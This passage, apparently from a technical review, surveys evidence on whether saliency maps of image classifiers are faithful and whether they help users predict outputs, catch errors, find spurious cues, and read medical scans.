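People prefer these maps. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps of 20 images from one to five, without telling them which network each map came from. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. The average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. But the networks with higher trust ratings made about twice as many errors on ordinary images from these two datasets.

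The evidence on faithfulness is more mixed. Adversarial training raised the deletion score of gradient maps on CIFAR-10, left it unchanged on ImageNette and slightly lowered it on Fashion MNIST. These scores compare different networks, and missing pixels may affect some networks more than others. Shah and colleagues' tests provide better evidence. Adversarially trained networks had positive DiffROAR scores, and their gradient maps marked the decisive digit without leaking into the other block.

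That result suggests that a gradient map can be a better guide to what determined a prediction when the network is adversarially trained. But a map's resemblance to the image is not good evidence that the map is faithful. The linear classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the first pixel, and its gradient map correctly shows this. The map of the classifier with weights (3, 4) looks more like the image because that classifier uses both pixels, but the two maps are equally faithful. Etmann and colleagues also caution against equating alignment with interpretability, partly because alignment depends on how the image is represented, such as its colour space.

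Training can also tie the maps to human annotations directly. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* trains networks to be more robust using saliency maps and the object boxes and outlines that people have already marked. If such a network's maps overlap the objects well, this is partly a result of the training and is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful.

A developer who uses adversarial training to get a cleaner map also gets a different classifier. On ImageNette, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 96.3% to 70.8%. The new map may describe the new network well, but it can't explain the old network's predictions, so a hospital that still uses the old network needs a map of that network, even if it looks noisy.

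## Whether maps help the people who use them

Even a faithful map can be useless to the person reading it, and people can come to believe something false because of an unfaithful one. User studies measure both effects by giving people a task, such as predicting a network's output or catching its mistakes, and ideally comparing their results with and without maps. People may do badly even when the map is faithful, because they misread it or because the task needs information that no map contains.

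### Predicting the network's output

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a VGG-16 network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants studied 12 similar examples and the network's results for them. Half also saw LRP maps of the examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about.

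Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, against 55.1% for those without, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by always answering "yes", since the network detected the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs. Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4% of the correct detections but only 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, apparently for the participants with maps.

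The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed features that the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the answers from those with maps were things that a map can mark, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% from those without maps. Participants with maps mentioned background and colour less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from causes such as contrast and lighting, which don't belong to particular pixels.

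A larger experiment included the gradient map itself. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and gave them three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this.
- **Leaves.** The network distinguished two plant families whose leaves people can't tell apart by shape.
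- **Foxes.** The network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to learn when it would go wrong.

Each person did one task with one kind of map. They studied five images with the network's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images without maps, and repeated this twice. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without using the network. Results from this second group show whether any heatmap would help, perhaps by making people pay closer attention.

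The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, averaged over the three rounds. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Maps shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
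| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Striking regions, network ignored | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The gradient map was among the least helpful methods for huskies and wolves and among the most helpful for leaves, perhaps because the two tasks need different levels of detail. A coarse Grad-CAM map is enough to show that a network is using snow, but recognising a leaf by its veins or margin requires finer detail.

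No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of the image the network used but not what it detected there. For example, a map can show that the network used the ears, but not whether it responded to pointed ears or round ones. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more alike. This correlation is suggestive at best, because there were only three tasks and the fox task differed from the others in more than one way.

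They also checked whether the methods with better deletion scores were more useful, and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because Tomsett and colleagues found that deletion scores measure it poorly, and the methods also differ in resolution, noise and much else.

### Catching the network's mistakes

In practice, users more often need to decide whether to accept a prediction. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a ResNet-34's top label. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw one of three kinds of heatmap, and others also saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

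They had also planned to include the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, but dropped all three after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The main study used Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the prediction. The third heatmap came from a separate network that marks conspicuous objects without using the classifier.

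The network had classified a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The remaining third were adversarial images. The table gives the average accuracy of people's decisions.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous objects, classifier ignored | 72.1% | 61.7% |
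| Three training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the heatmaps did not differ significantly, and the one that ignored the classifier did about as well as the others. People did significantly better with the training photographs than with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people shown either extremal perturbation or the training photographs did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score.

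The maps seem more helpful if we exclude the adversarial images and weight the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time, people without maps 84.8%, and people with maps up to 88.8%. But people shown maps that did not depend on the classifier also beat the automatic rule by at least about six points, so pointing out the object may account for much of the benefit.

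Nguyen and colleagues also say that maps hurt performance on ordinary dog photographs compared with the network alone. But people who saw no maps also scored below the network's 81.1%, so this comparison doesn't show that the maps were the cause. Most of these people were not dog experts, and they overruled a classifier that was better at identifying breeds than they were.

Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used training photographs averaged 76.7%. These groups are very small, and no researcher worked without an explanation.

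Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, studied how convincing explanations are when the network is wrong. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a Grad-CAM map for one prediction of a bird's species and judged whether the prediction was correct. Participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

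In another task, participants saw maps for four possible classes, without the class names. They chose the class they thought was correct and the class they thought the network had predicted. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Grad-CAM task | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: find the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds: find the predicted class | 69.2% | 53.6% |
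| ImageNet: find the correct class | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet: find the predicted class | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the network misclassified a bird, people could often tell which class it had chosen but did no better than chance at identifying the correct one. This doesn't necessarily mean the maps are faulty, because a faithful map shows what led the network to its answer, and that may contain no clue to the right one.

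Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions, even wrong ones. However, they compared the results with chance rather than with a group that saw no map, because people who see neither a map nor a class name have no basis for answering. Their results therefore show that people trusted many wrong predictions that came with maps, but not that the maps increased this trust. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises other parts of the study's design, such as asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts. That criticism mainly concerns methods that compare image patches with training examples, and it applies less to the four-way choice, which has a right answer.

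### Finding faults and hidden cues

Developers may also use maps to find out what is wrong with a network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Julius Adebayo and three co-workers deliberately introduced four kinds of fault and compared the maps of faulty and normal networks.

The maps did best with the bird-and-dog network, which gave the expected class for 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them. Every method tested gave the background substantial weight.

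The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels in the training data. The team trained one network with 10% of its labels flipped and compared its maps of the mislabelled images with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The two networks' maps had similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99. When the team reset a network's upper layers to simulate an accident, the maps from guided backpropagation and related methods hardly changed, as in earlier randomisation tests.

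The fourth fault was giving a network images of a kind it had not been trained on. Two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on digits, were given images of clothing. Their gradient maps had a structural similarity of 0.70, but their rankings of the pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001). A person comparing the maps by eye could easily miss that one network had not been trained on clothing.

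The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend each classifier for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the conditions.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
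| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels, mainly because of its predictions rather than its maps. They rejected the classifiers with reset weights or unfamiliar breeds for the same reason. This was sensible because the errors were obvious. The background condition is a better test of the maps. There, most participants said that the map did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. Every participant saw maps, so the study can't show how people would have rated the classifiers without them. Participants who were not warned about hidden cues also struggled in Adebayo and colleagues' later study.

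Even so, researchers have used maps to find cues that nobody planted. In the best-known case, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP maps to show that their Fisher vector model recognised some horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had this tag. When the researchers removed it, the model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the model classified the car as a horse.

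This experiment confirmed what researchers had only suspected from the maps, as changing the padding had done for the aeroplanes. Neither discovery used the plain gradient map, and the horse classifier was not a convolutional network. But both show that a map can be useful without being perfectly faithful, as long as it leads researchers to a feature they can test.

Without a further test, a saliency map supports only a guess about what the network has learned. In an example from Alqaraawi and colleagues, the map for a correctly detected train highlighted the rails, and the map for a false alarm highlighted lines that looked like rails. They suggest that the network may have learned to recognise trains by rails. Removing the rails from some photographs and adding them to others would test this idea.

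### Maps of medical scans

Most of the medical evidence compares maps with lesions that experts have marked, so it concerns only localisation. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and one for pneumonia. They measured how well a pixel's saliency predicted whether the pixel lay inside the marked area, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be 1 for a perfect map.

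| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of all the marked areas | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which combines integrated gradients over whole regions, was the only method to beat the average of the marked areas, a single map that is the same for every patient and uses no classifier. On pneumothorax, the gradient map did significantly worse than this average. Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained for localisation if the aim is to locate the disease, which is sound advice whether or not the maps are faithful. They also note that a classifier may detect pneumothorax by the chest tube used to treat it, much of which can lie outside the marked area.

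Two of their other tests check whether the maps depend on the network. One, the weight-randomisation test, scrambles all the weights, and a method passes if this changes a map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray does. Guided backpropagation passed on both collections, while the gradient map passed on pneumonia but failed on pneumothorax. This nearly reverses the 2018 result on photographs, probably because of the pass mark. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a method that largely copies the image may produce similar maps for different patients and pass easily.

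The remaining test compared maps from separately trained networks. For two networks of the same design trained on pneumothorax, the average similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, compared with 0.976 for two networks trained to outline the disease. Such disagreement would reasonably worry a doctor, but two classifiers can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the maps need not agree.

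Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a broader comparison of seven methods on ten conditions visible on chest X-rays, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta. Two radiologists marked the correct areas, and three others independently marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its maps overlapped the correct areas 24% less on average than the second group's markings did. Its highest-scoring point also fell inside the correct area 29% less often. The gap was largest for lung lesions, and maps generally did worse on small or irregular abnormalities.

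These results also concern only localisation, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether the classifier or the saliency method causes the errors. Their classifier detected support devices such as pacemakers and tubes very well, yet Grad-CAM's highest point landed on the device only about a third of the time. The map may have missed the evidence, or the classifier may have inferred the device from something else in the image.

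Other scans give similar results. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed accurately to its core. The paper proposes a rival method, so the comparison calls for some caution. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found that maps of eye photographs agreed with the medical criteria for glaucoma on the researchers' own images but not on images from other sources, where the networks were also less accurate.

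Good localisation would not show that a map is faithful either, since a map can highlight a breast lesion that hardly affects the prediction, as in Poolpol and colleagues' example. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that a commercial prototype's diagnostic performance fell by 8.6% but its saliency maps stayed the same. Experts who tried to identify the altered X-rays were right less than 44.8% of the time, so they could not reliably detect the changes by eye.

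Arun and colleagues cite a study of diabetic eye disease in which adding maps to the network's predictions did not further improve clinicians' diagnoses. They also cite a survey in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly. Those ratings show that the specialists found the maps plausible, but they don't show whether the maps improved the specialists' decisions.

### Accuracy, confidence and preference in 2026

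*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tries to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. People solved logic puzzles on their own, then saw an AI system's answer, and finally saw an explanation, which was either text from a language model or a heatmap. At each stage they could change their answer and rate their confidence. The researchers paid them for correct answers and told them that the system had been right about 76% of the time.

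Accuracy rose after people saw the system's answer but didn't rise further once they saw the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation, which is troubling because people became more certain without becoming more accurate. The overall result doesn't isolate the effect of the heatmaps, and a logic puzzle is quite different from a photograph or a scan. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so some of the added confidence may have come from having another chance to consider the answer.

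Ratings can be misleading for a similar reason. In the study by Bhusal and colleagues, students put more trust in the less accurate networks. They didn't have to predict an output or catch an error, so their ratings cannot show whether the maps would have helped them do either.

Other recent studies give people a task but measure how well a picture communicates a class. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people saw heatmaps of photographs that contained at least two objects and had to identify the class the model was focusing on. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants saw a heatmap beside a partly hidden image and named the object. *SketchXplain* (2026) showed people photographs, saliency maps and sketches of faces for half a second or less, and compared how often they chose the same emotion as the AI system.

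These tasks are harder to distort than ratings, but as with localisation tests, a map that neatly outlines the object can score well even if the network relied on something else.

To test whether faithfulness itself helps, researchers have to vary it while keeping everything else about the maps the same. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this with heatmaps on graphs of values over time. The researchers decide in advance which part of each graph determines a simulated AI system's answer. They then show each participant heatmaps that overlap that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and measure how well the participant learns to predict the system's answers. The artificial setting makes this control possible, since nobody can specify the correct map of an ordinary photograph so exactly.
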